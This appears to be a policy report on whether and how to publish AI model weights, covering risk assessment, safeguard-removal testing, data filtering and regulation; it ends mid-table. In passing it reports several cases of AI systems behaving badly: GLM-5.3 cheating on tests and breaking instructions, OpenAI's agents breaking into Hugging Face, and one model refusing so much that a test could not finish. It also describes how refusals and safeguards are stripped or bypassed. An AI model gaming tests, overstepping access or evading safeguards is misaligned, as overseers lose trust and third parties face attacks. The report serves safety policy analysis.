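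Anthropic requires most users to let it keep records of their work, which helps it detect misuse. Anthropic, or a thief, may also be able to learn from these records where its customers are vulnerable. By November it also held about 30,600 unpublished findings. Many may be minor or mistaken, but a thief could use the real ones without access to the model, so the list needs to be protected as strongly as the model's weights.

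Internal use carries the same risk, because the developer's staff get the model before any partner does and may face fewer restrictions. Someone outside the team that runs the model should be able to see who uses its dangerous features and for what.

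## Deciding whether to publish a model's weights

Publishing the weights is the only stage of a release that a developer can never reverse. This matters little if the model has no dangerous abilities, but it makes the decision hard when the model can do something harmful that no downloadable model can do yet. The Chinese company Z.ai faced such a decision in August 2026 with GLM-5.3. On one test, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on software about as often as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public four months earlier.

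### What open weights give and what they remove

Open weights let people adapt a model cheaply, keep their data private and depend less on the developer. Users still have the model if the developer raises prices, changes its rules or goes out of business. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the July letter against prohibiting open weights, adds that organisations could use cheap, specialised models for everyday tasks and save frontier models for the problems that need them.

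Publishing weights also helps researchers. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that companies regularly retire closed models, after which nobody can repeat an experiment on them. Some studies also need a model without safety filters, for example to simulate how people really talk, including when they insult each other. Open weights also let many organisations decide what a model should refuse, whereas the developer of a closed model decides this for everyone.

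Publishing weights alone does not bring all of these benefits. Researchers also need the training data to find out where a model's bias comes from, and developers often keep that data to themselves. Open weights save small firms the cost of training, which was about $6 million for the Llama 2 models at early 2024 prices and is far more for a leading model now. But Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open weights do much to reduce the concentration of power among chip makers.

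A developer that publishes a model's weights loses most of its control over the model. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute, monitoring, filters and bans no longer reach every user. A model's refusals are also easy to remove. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under a common label for models that no longer refuse requests.

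Companies that run open models for customers can restore a little control, because they know which model they are running and could watch for misuse. That would catch misuse by people who can't afford the machines to run a large model themselves, but not by a criminal group that runs its own copy.

### Marginal risk, step by step

The marginal risk of publishing a model's weights is the risk it adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. For example, an open model that explains how to pick a lock adds little danger if libraries already have the same instructions. Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing marginal risk and tried them on automated searches for software flaws.

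| Step | Question | Their answer in 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat | Who would misuse the model, and how? | Hackers, small groups and states would look for flaws to exploit |
| Existing risk | How much of this happens without open models? | A lot, because attackers have long had automated tools and need only one flaw |
| Existing defences | What already limits the harm? | Layered security, defenders who search first, and rewards for reporting flaws |
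| Marginal risk | What would open models add? | No known evidence that attackers had used one successfully |
| Ease of defence | Can defenders adapt? | Yes, because models also help them find flaws and notice attacks |
| Uncertainty | What does the answer assume? | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and use them, and stronger models don't greatly change the balance |

They concluded that the marginal risk was low. The same steps gave the opposite answer for fake sexual images of real people. Open image models let people without special skills make such images of a particular person, and people were already doing so. The models could also run on a phone, so there was no practical way to stop them spreading.

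By autumn 2026 the answer for software flaws had changed, mainly at the fourth step. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests on a set of known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 56. The difference could easily be chance. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, gives the same figures and reports that in another test GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 of 100 tasks, while its predecessor GLM-5.2 did so in none.

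Even a success rate of four in 100 can be dangerous, because an attacker can try many times at little cost. In a further experiment, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws into a working attack. Doing so took 20 minutes of a person's attention, eight hours of computing and $20.40.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in portraying open models as dangerous. But Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. A bigger gap in the evidence is that these tests measured what the model can do, not what criminals have done with it.

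The first step also needs a more specific answer than "hackers". States already employ people who can do this work. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, but a model running privately could help criminals with many tasks at once. If he is right, a test of one skill will understate how much criminals gain.

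The assumption at the sixth step, that defenders keep better access to the best tools, still holds for those whom Anthropic and OpenAI have vetted, but it is much weaker for everyone else. Even before GLM-5.3 came out, open-source maintainers were far behind on fixing the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. It no longer seems reasonable to call the marginal risk of a model like GLM-5.3 low.

The result also depends on what the model is compared with. If every developer compares its model only with the best one already available, small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Ten releases that each raise the risk by 5 per cent raise it by 63 per cent in total (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), though each developer could truthfully call its own contribution small. A developer should therefore also measure its model against a limit that stays fixed when others release new models.

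Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework isn't enough to decide whether to release a model. It doesn't compare the added risk with the benefits, account for the downsides of withholding the model, or cover dangers nobody has thought of.

### What to do when the evidence is missing

The best-known case for withholding some models is *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues. They accepted that open release had done a lot of good, but argued that some models expected soon would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. They doubted that lessons from open-source software apply to AI models, because nobody can patch a dangerous ability out of the copies that attackers hold.

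Seger and colleagues also looked for other ways to get the benefits of publishing weights. For example, outside researchers could study a closed model through special access, and the public could have a say in how the company runs the model. These substitutes work better for some benefits than for others. A university can do many safety studies through a well-designed connection to the developer's servers, but a hospital that must keep its records on site needs the weights.

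Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven studies of misuse, including the cyber part of the paper by Seger and colleagues, and found six of the analyses incomplete. They thought the paper gave no evidence of marginal risk for cyberattacks, but added that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily wrong. The paper's warning about cyberattacks looks better supported now than it did in 2024.

The two groups disagree more about who should have to provide evidence than about the facts. Kapoor and colleagues want evidence of added harm before anyone concludes that open models are dangerous. Seger and colleagues want a careful risk assessment before a developer publishes a model's weights, which it can't undo. Kapoor and colleagues' approach makes sense while models are weak, because a mistake does limited damage and people learn from each release. Seger and colleagues' approach makes more sense once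 a single mistake could kill many people.

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that advises the president, found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions later. It advised the government to collect evidence about risks, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a model crossed them.

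A weakness of monitoring before restricting is that the evidence may come from a model that is already public. Monitoring works best if the government also tests closed models, because they usually reach a dangerous ability first. Claude Mythos Preview provided this kind of early warning in April 2026, and the governments and companies that saw it had about four months to decide what to do when an open model caught up.

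### Why refusals say little about an open model

In 2026 the non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 offensive cyber tasks and biology tasks with both harmful and legitimate uses. The model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

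CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports more mixed results. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 cyber requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when the testers used publicly known tricks to get around its safeguards. But it never refused in ten long tasks that required it to build an attack and stated no malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often than the US ones.

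The two results are consistent if GLM-5.2 reacts more to how a request sounds than to what the work could do. SaferAI's "none" therefore probably reflects the wording of its tasks as much as it reflects the model. Neither result matters very much for an open-weight model. CAISI calls its own figures a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals.

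The same problem limits the safeguards on GLM-5.3. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen report that the company trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. Z.ai had taken less care with GLM-5.2, for which it published no safety framework. But the screening and monitoring protect only services that keep them switched on. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time.

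### Testing the worst case

A developer should therefore test what a model can do after someone removes its safeguards and tries to make it more dangerous. OpenAI did this in 2025 before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and colleagues describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

The team acted as a capable attacker with plenty of computing power. For biology, it trained gpt-oss further on tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model search the web. For cyberattacks, it trained the model in a programming environment on security puzzles that require breaking into a practice system. It then ran the altered models through OpenAI's tests for whether a model has reached the High capability threshold.

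The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, an OpenAI model that was below that threshold in both fields. It may have added slightly to what other open-weight models could do in biology, but it did not advance the frontier much. OpenAI cited these results as part of its reason for publishing the weights. The design is good because a developer needs to compare a model with both a fixed limit and what people can already download.

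The tests could still have underestimated the danger. OpenAI was judging its own product, although outside experts reviewed the method. A more patient attacker might find better training material, and later tools can make an old model more useful than it was at release. The developer can't withdraw published weights if a later test gives a worse result, so a model that falls just short of the limit in its worst-case test is not safe to publish.

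*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) provides software for measuring how much more dangerous a model becomes when its safeguards are removed. A small difference is reassuring only if the model can do little harm with or without them. The difference is also small when the safeguards never worked, because a model that already helps with every request is as dangerous as it would be with its safeguards removed.

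Testers also have to read what the model did, because a score can mislead in either direction. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the security company Irregular saw GLM-5.3 succeed at multi-stage attacks but break its instructions in separate tests. A model that cheats on an exercise gets a higher score than its skill deserves, but a talent for getting around rules is itself worrying in a model that can attack computers.

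### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

If the worst-case test shows a dangerous ability, the developer can try to build a model that never learns it. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance* (2025).

The researchers trained several versions of a language model with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. For some versions, they first removed documents that might help someone make a biological weapon. A list of suspicious terms picked out candidate documents, and a small language model could then check which of those were about dangerous biology. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

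The filtered models scored close to random guessing on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. They then tried to teach the models the missing material, with up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models that had learned the material and then received conventional safety training, because it is much easier to train a model out of refusing than to teach it knowledge it never had.

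But 300 million tokens is only about one two-thousandth of the original training text. A state could afford to train on much more, though it would also have to find enough good material. The study's models were also small, and a much larger one might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology.

The most important limit of filtering is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if somebody puts it in the prompt or lets the model search for it. Filtering raises the skill an attacker needs, because the attacker has to know what to look for. A developer should give the model a search tool in its worst-case test, as OpenAI did, or the developer will overestimate how well the filter works.

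Filtering also takes knowledge away from honest users. A vaccine researcher may need some of the removed virology and would have to use a closed model instead. That seems a fair trade-off if the filter is narrow, because most people who download a model never ask about the transmissibility of viruses.

#### Why filtering suits biology better than cyberattacks

Making a biological weapon requires specialised facts, many of which are in a small part of the scientific literature. Developers can filter that part out of the training data and still have a model that explains photosynthesis or helps a nurse check a dose.

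Finding a software flaw depends much more on general skill. A model has to read code, work out what it does and find the mistakes in it, as it does when repairing bugs. A developer could remove every article about computer attacks from the training data and still end up with a model that is good at attacking software, because it can't also remove the programming material and keep a useful programming assistant. Software also gives quicker feedback than biology, where testing an idea means waiting for a laboratory experiment. A model can run an attack in a test environment and try again when it fails, and so discover what was filtered out of its training data.

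Defenders also want cyber abilities. Z.ai argued that small security teams and open-source maintainers should have access to advanced cyber defence tools, and an effective filter would take those tools from them too. For cyber abilities, the realistic choice is to publish a model that has them or to withhold it, at least until defenders have made good use of restricted access.

### Training a model to resist changes

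Another approach is to make the safeguards hard to remove. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Rishub Tamirisa, Bhrugu Bharathi and colleagues repeatedly simulated attempts to retrain a model while they were training it. After each simulated attempt, they adjusted the original weights so that the next would achieve less. Their models kept the safeguards through retraining attacks of thousands of steps, but lost some general ability.

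Xiangyu Qi, Boyi Wei and colleagues re-examined this method and another in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), and found that small changes to the simulated attack sometimes defeated the protection. They warned that such tests can easily make a safeguard look more durable than it is, because the researchers who design a defence usually also choose the attacks.

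Once the weights are public, the developer has to defend against every future attempt to retrain the model, including by people who can work in private for years. Tamper resistance may still be useful against people who try only briefly, but so far it does not justify publishing a model that would be too dangerous without it. A developer that wants to rely on tamper resistance should give outside teams the weights, a large budget and several months to break it, and should publish the teams' failed attempts as well as their successful ones.

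Companies also sell or give away separate filters. Mistral's Shieldstral, for example, is a small open-weight model that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. A school that runs an open model can use Shieldstral to keep pupils from seeing unsuitable answers. But an attacker will not install such a filter, so it cannot make releasing a dangerous model any safer.

### The dispute of July 2026

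Moonshot's Kimi K3 brought the debate over open-weight models to Washington. Moonshot reported that the model outperformed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. The Trump administration had been considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

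The letter defending open weights appeared on 24 July. Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 signatories that day, and PPC Land counted 77 a few days later. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) put the number at 235 by 2 August. OpenAI signed late, and Anthropic did not sign.

The signatories' best argument about safety is that closed models can fail too. Thieves may steal one, staff may misuse it, and outsiders may never learn that it has a fault. If a few closed models do most of society's work, such a fault could affect everybody at once. The signatories want protections to address demonstrated harms, and they reject the assumption that closed systems are safer by default. The Next Web gives their argument some support, reporting that the research group Far.ai found hundreds of general ways around the safeguards of two closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

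Some closed models are badly protected, but that doesn't make open ones safe. A company can fix its closed model when somebody reports a way around the safeguards. Demonstrated harm is also a risky standard for an irreversible release, because the harm may not appear until months after the weights are published.

Anthropic replied on 27 July in a post by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He said the company had never asked for a ban on open weights and called models without dangerous abilities a public good. Forbidding US businesses to use Chinese models would not stop criminals from using them, he wrote, and would mainly protect US developers from competition. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before their release. (How governments could require such tests belongs with the other legal measures.)

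Amodei disagreed with the letter's view of defence, and thought wide access was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. His main example was biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. The argument is strong for biology but less clear for software, because a company that controls its own code can sometimes repair it within days.

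### What the Hugging Face case supports

Supporters of open weights often cite the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's staff used GLM-5.2 to investigate it after closed models had blocked the work. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

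Both describe real defenders. Hugging Face employs engineers who could set up a large model on their own servers during a crisis. A hospital with a scanner that no longer receives updates gets little from the same weights, while the gang attacking it may get a lot.

The Hugging Face incident is a good reason to keep models like GLM-5.2 available, but it is much weaker evidence on whether to publish a model that attacks software as well as Claude Mythos Preview does. Hugging Face needed a model that could do the work without stolen credentials leaving the company, not the strongest model. CAISI rated GLM-5.2's cyber abilities about level with those of Claude Opus 4.6 and well below those of the best closed models. On CAISI's Chrome test, which counts partial progress towards an attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent and Mythos Preview 57 per cent.

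Vetted access would now solve part of the problem. Anthropic's Defense Access tier covers the investigation of break-ins, and a company that had joined beforehand would be less likely to have its requests refused. It would still have to send the attacker's data to Anthropic and depend on Anthropic's permission in an emergency.

### A procedure for deciding

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that developers use a careful risk assessment, rather than ideology or commercial pressure, to decide how open a release should be. A developer could do this in six steps.

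1. Before training, decide whether the weights might become public. If so, filter dangerous biology out of the training data, because it is very hard to remove later.
2. Write down the limit for each dangerous ability, and who may approve a release, before anyone knows the model's scores.
3. Test the finished model at its worst, without safeguards, with further training and with search and programming tools. Let an outside team repeat the most important tests.
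4. Compare the result with the fixed limit and with the best model that people can already download. Go through the six steps of the marginal-risk method for each serious misuse, and name the people who would gain.
5. If the model is well below the limit, publish it. If it is above the limit but clearly adds nothing to what is already available, withholding it achieves little. If it is above the limit and adds something, keep the weights and look for other ways to provide the benefits, such as vetted access, a less capable open version or research access.
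6. Offer the model as a hosted service for some months before publishing any weights. People will find uses and faults that the tests missed, and during that time the developer can still switch the model off.

Suppose a model completes 30 per cent of a set of attack tasks in its worst-case test, and the limit is 50 per cent. The developer can publish it even if the best open model completes only 20 per cent, because 30 is well below the limit. If the limit were 25 per cent, the same model would exceed it and would score ten points higher than any model attackers can already download, so the developer should wait. The decision in this example depends mostly on the limit. Nobody yet knows how to translate a test score into a number of successful attacks, so a developer has to set the limit by judgement and explain the reasons.

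Judged by this procedure, Z.ai published GLM-5.3 too early. The model could do things that no earlier open model could, and the company knew it was unusually good at attacks. Two weeks is also too short for most organisations to install fixes, let alone for volunteers to write them. A few months of hosted access for defenders would have given many of the same people the same help. The case for publishing would have been stronger if Z.ai had believed a comparable open model was about to appear anyway.

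The decision about a given model can change in either direction. A developer that withheld a model because of its cyber abilities should reconsider when another open model has the same abilities, or when the owners of the most important software have patched it. For biology, better screening of synthetic DNA orders or faster vaccine production would reduce the harm a release could do. Safeguards that outside attackers failed to break after months of trying would also be a reason to publish.

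Evidence that criminals had used an open model in attacks they couldn't have carried out before would be a reason to lower the limit for the next one. So would a new technique that made older open models much more capable, since it would show that earlier worst-case tests had been too mild. Developers should look for such techniques themselves by retesting their published models every few months, so that they can warn the people who have to defend against models that can't be recalled.

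## Getting developers and governments to follow the same rules

Z.ai published GLM-5.3 about four months after Anthropic withheld a model with similar cyber abilities. Withholding it gave defenders little more than those months. How much a developer gains by withholding a model depends on how many others do the same.

### Why one developer's restraint achieves little

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) argues that a dangerous model could be released even if every developer means well. Suppose several developers could each publish such a model, and each independently estimates whether publication would do more good than harm. Some will be too optimistic. One release is enough to make the model available, so in effect the most optimistic developer decides for everyone. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse.

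If 20 independent developers each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly releasing a dangerous model, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. If one of them promises never to release it, the chance falls only to 62 per cent. If ten promise, it falls to 40 per cent, and if all but one promise, it is still 5 per cent. Each new promise reduces the risk by more than the one before, so the last holdouts matter most. If nobody promises but better judgement halves every developer's chance of error to 2.5 per cent, the chance of at least one release also falls to about 40 per cent.

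The calculation assumes that all 20 developers can build the model, that they make their mistakes independently, that they care only about the common good, and that the harm is the same whoever releases it. When a capability is new, perhaps only three developers have it, and the chance is 14 per cent, rising as others catch up. Real developers also gain money and prestige from a release, which makes a wrong decision more likely.

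The developers' mistakes are probably correlated, because they use similar tests and read the same papers. If all 20 relied entirely on one test that misled them 5 per cent of the time, the chance of a wrong release would be only 5 per cent, but all 20 would make the mistake together. If a shared flaw misled everyone 3 per cent of the time, and separate mistakes brought each developer's total to 5 per cent, the chance of at least one wrong release would be about 36 per cent.

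Correlation between developers' judgments therefore weakens the curse, but it also weakens the most obvious remedy, a majority vote. If 20 developers judged independently, a majority would almost never be wrong at once, but developers that share a flawed test will vote for the same mistake.

Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that developers could pool their evidence, or follow a law or custom that settles who decides. A developer that cannot talk to the others can consider how a majority of them would vote, or require a larger expected benefit before it acts. In one of their models, where estimates are typically off by 1 unit, a lone developer should act on any expected benefit above zero. The best threshold rises to 0.54 units with two developers and 1 unit with four.

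Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history may not favour their advice. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US study of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against leaking it. A reply titled *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on this concession. Bostrom and his co-authors answer that people may remember dissenters who were proved right more readily than those who did damage, and that earlier societies may have discouraged dissent too much for other reasons.

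The objection is strong for leaks that expose a company's or government's misconduct, because the people who would vote often want to hide it. It is much weaker for model weights, because nobody can take them back once they are released, and developers often have a commercial reason to release them.

### Openness and the leader's margin

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) looks at how publishing affects the race between developers. If everyone has the same algorithms and code, developers differ mainly in their chips and data. More of them then stay close to the leader, which leaves the leader less room for caution.

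Bostrom gives the example of a safety measure that takes six months to design and test once the rest of the system works. A developer with a nine-month lead could do this work and still be three months ahead. If open publication had cut its lead to four months, it would end up two months behind. A developer also needs a large enough lead to accept a safety measure that makes its system slower or less capable.

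Theft shortens a lead in the same way, so this is also an argument for security. But a lead only makes caution possible, and a company may use it to win customers instead. Bostrom also sees advantages in openness, which makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself and lets outsiders spot safety problems that the developer has overlooked. He thinks people fool themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its abilities, because they get less feedback on safety.

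He therefore favours openness about safety methods, goals and how a project is run, and worries most about publishing code and science late in the race. Openness about capabilities helps governments prepare but may also spur competitors on. A developer could publish early and stop later, as OpenAI did, but its openness would then no longer be a believable promise to share the benefits.

### Five ways to make a rule common

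| Means | Whom it binds | What it can require | What happens to those who break it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company promises | Companies that join | Anything they agree on | Bad publicity |
| Customers' and insurers' conditions | Developers that want the contract or the cover | Audits, security standards, notice of breaches | Lost sales, higher premiums, refused claims |
| Law | Developers that operate or sell in the territory | Security measures, incident reports, tests before release | Fines, or orders to withdraw a model |
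| Export control | Anyone who sends controlled items abroad | A licence before weights leave the country | Fines or prison |
| Agreement between states | Governments, which then bind their companies | Common minimum rules | Sanctions, or loss of the agreement's benefits |

### Promises between companies

Twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models, but Bengio and colleagues note that most such measures are still voluntary. A company can drop a voluntary promise when it becomes burdensome, as Anthropic did with its commitment to reduce its own risks regardless of what competitors do.

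*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes promises that one party can make alone from those that need several parties' consent, and unconditional promises from those that depend on what others do. A conditional promise would suit security well. For example, five developers could each agree to adopt SL4 once the other four had signed, so none would have to slow down alone. To make the promise harder to break, each could deposit money that it would lose if an outside audit found it had not met SL4.

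The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is much looser. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers ways of organising oversight, such as internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but sets no minimum level of security. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. It also leaves out the Chinese developers that publish some of the strongest open-weight models.

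Antitrust law limits what competitors can agree on. Sharing signs of an attack is fairly safe, and US antitrust authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. An agreement to delay new models is riskier, because companies that jointly withhold products may keep prices high and shut out smaller competitors. Developers can reduce this risk by agreeing only on published safety conditions, letting any company join, and leaving prices and launch dates to each member. If they need a common pause, it would be better for a government to order it.

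### Customers and insurers

A bank or ministry can refuse to buy from a developer that has not passed an outside security test. This can work faster than legislation, and a few large customers may be enough to change a developer's practices. But customers mostly care about their own data and whether the service works. A bank loses little if a thief copies the model's weights and uses them against a hospital, so it has little reason to pay more to prevent that. Customers also have little influence over a developer that gives its weights away.

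If courts made developers pay for harm to third parties, insurers would have a reason to care about that harm. They could offer lower premiums for better security, as they already do with cyber insurance. However, they have little data to price a rare disaster, and the damage could exceed what they could pay. In late 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers were asking US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies. Such exclusions would leave developers uninsured against those risks and give them no guidance on how to become safer.

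### The European code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers general-purpose AI and has the most detailed security rules of the measures considered here. Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, but they can also show this in other ways. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, while Meta refused. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, according to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The first list of signatories included no Chinese companies.

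The security commitment applies to models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. Signatories must say which attackers they intend to withstand, including outside criminals and insiders. They must keep a register of every device and place that holds unreleased weights, encrypt stored copies, limit output from interfaces that can reach the weights, and check the backgrounds of people who could read or change them. They may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim. If they suspect someone has taken a model's weights, they have five days to report it to the EU's AI Office.

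The code doesn't set a security level, and its list of attackers covers foreign states only under "other expected threat actors". A developer could therefore aim for something like SL3 and argue that it had complied.

The code exempts a model if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This is the availability test in legal form, but the code compares the models' general capabilities when it should compare their dangerous capabilities.

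The controls also protect weights far better than they protect training methods. Developers even have to tell the AI Office about new designs that make training much more efficient, so a thief could steal those designs from the regulator as well.

The code lists staged access to a model, including not publishing the weights at first, as one example of a safety measure. Developers can choose other measures instead.

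The underlying law has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could start enforcing it on 2 August 2026 by demanding information or access to a model, or by recalling one. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signing the code does not guarantee that a company will avoid fines. The Wikipedia article says regulators will assume that companies following the code comply with the law, but the code itself, in Zacherl's copy (*Code of Practice*, 2025), says that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

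CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the code may also influence practice outside Europe. That is plausible for security, because a developer that uses the same model weights worldwide can't easily protect them only in Europe.

Britain has a voluntary code on AI cybersecurity, which it hopes will inform a global standard. The British technology ministry (DSIT)'s *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI* also promised binding requirements for the few companies developing the most powerful systems. By autumn 2026 the government had not introduced a bill to impose them.

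### American state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering. The law doesn't prescribe a level of protection, so a company can comply with a modest plan as long as it describes the plan honestly.

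California generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. Theft of model weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer would not have to report a spy who copied a model and kept it secret. The European code would require a report of the same theft. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, while the maximum European fine for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would be $600 million.

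New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's SB 53. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Overlapping laws create paperwork, but one document may satisfy several of them. METR (2025) drafted a model framework that combines requirements from the European code and SB 53.

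Neither state law stops a developer from publishing model weights. Both laws may also face federal challenges, because President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to contest state AI laws in court.

### The export control that never took effect

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Open-weight models were exempt, as were closed models less powerful than the best open one. A company would also have needed a licence to run its own model in a foreign data centre, with exceptions for companies from the US and close allies.

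In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the rule and would not enforce it. It said the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

Export controls on model weights mainly affect companies that ask for permission. They can usefully stop a developer from placing copies in badly guarded foreign data centres, but they do little to stop theft. Measuring training compute also becomes less useful as developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing power.

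### Why China and the United States support open weights

Chinese developers have good commercial reasons to publish weights. Foreign customers who would not send their data to a Chinese company can run its model on their own machines. US restrictions on chip exports limit how many customers a Chinese developer can serve itself, and open weights let others provide the computing power. Publishing also attracts staff and attention. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage in a fast-changing technology.

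The Chinese government supports open-source AI partly to share the technology with developing countries, a theme of its July 2025 action plan for global AI governance. Widespread use of Chinese models also gives China influence over technical standards and makes its companies less dependent on American suppliers. But a safety framework issued under the government's guidance in September 2025 warned that open models can make misuse easier.

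The US government has similar reasons. America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, encourages open models because they help start-ups and organisations with sensitive data, and because they could become global standards. It lets developers decide whether to publish their models. When the administration talked in 2026 of sanctions on Chinese laboratories, it was therefore concerned as much with whose open models people would use as with whether open models were safe.

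Each government fears that if it restricts its own developers, the world will adopt the other country's models. A general ban on open weights is therefore unlikely. A narrow agreement has a better chance, because a model that could help someone start an epidemic threatens both countries. They could withhold such models while still publishing most others.

### Agreements between states

National laws can recreate the unilateralist's curse among countries. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if every developer obeys its own government, the country with the most optimistic view of a technology is the most likely to allow it. Open weights released in just one permissive country can reach everyone.

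Giving every country a veto makes an agreement hard to update. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate export controls on weapons and sensitive technology, makes decisions by consensus. Russia is a member and has reportedly blocked many updates since 2022, so other members have introduced some controls on their own. China is not a member. An AI agreement would work better if a large majority could update its technical limits, though powerful states may refuse to join on those terms.

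Governments can write a fairly precise rule against publishing models that score above a certain level on a dangerous-capability test, and other countries can test any published model. A security rule would be harder to check, because no state wants foreign inspectors to learn how its companies protect their model weights. A first agreement could therefore cover the release of models and the reporting of thefts, and leave the details of security to each country.

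### Who pays for common rules

Security rules can protect large companies from competition. A programme that costs $50 million a year would take 0.25 per cent of a company's revenue if that revenue is $20 billion, but half of it if it is $100 million. Large companies also have more lawyers to influence how officials write the rules.

California's revenue threshold exempts small developers, but a small developer with a dangerous model can lose its weights just as easily. It would be better to base security requirements on what a model can do and help small companies meet them, for example by letting them rent space in a secure data centre that several developers share. Regulators should also publish companies' comments on draft rules, and drop requirements once equally capable open-weight models make them pointless.

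Countries without a frontier developer have a stronger complaint, because they would have to accept limits on open weights that they had little part in setting. They would also become more dependent on a few American or Chinese companies.

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered countries that gave up nuclear weapons help with peaceful nuclear technology. In the same way, an AI agreement could guarantee countries that accept its limits hosted access to withheld models, at a fair price and with a right of appeal if a company or government cuts them off. Hosted access can't replace weights for every user, so the agreement should restrict only models whose dangers are serious and well tested. It would also need to give these countries a vote on the limits, or they will have good reason to support any developer that keeps publishing its models.

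## Checking a developer's security and responding to a leak

A law or agreement that requires a certain level of security is useful only if someone can tell whether a developer has reached it. This is hard for outsiders, because a developer that published every detail of its defences would help thieves. Outsiders usually have to rely on one of four checks.

| Check | What it can show | What it can miss |
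| --- | --- | --- |
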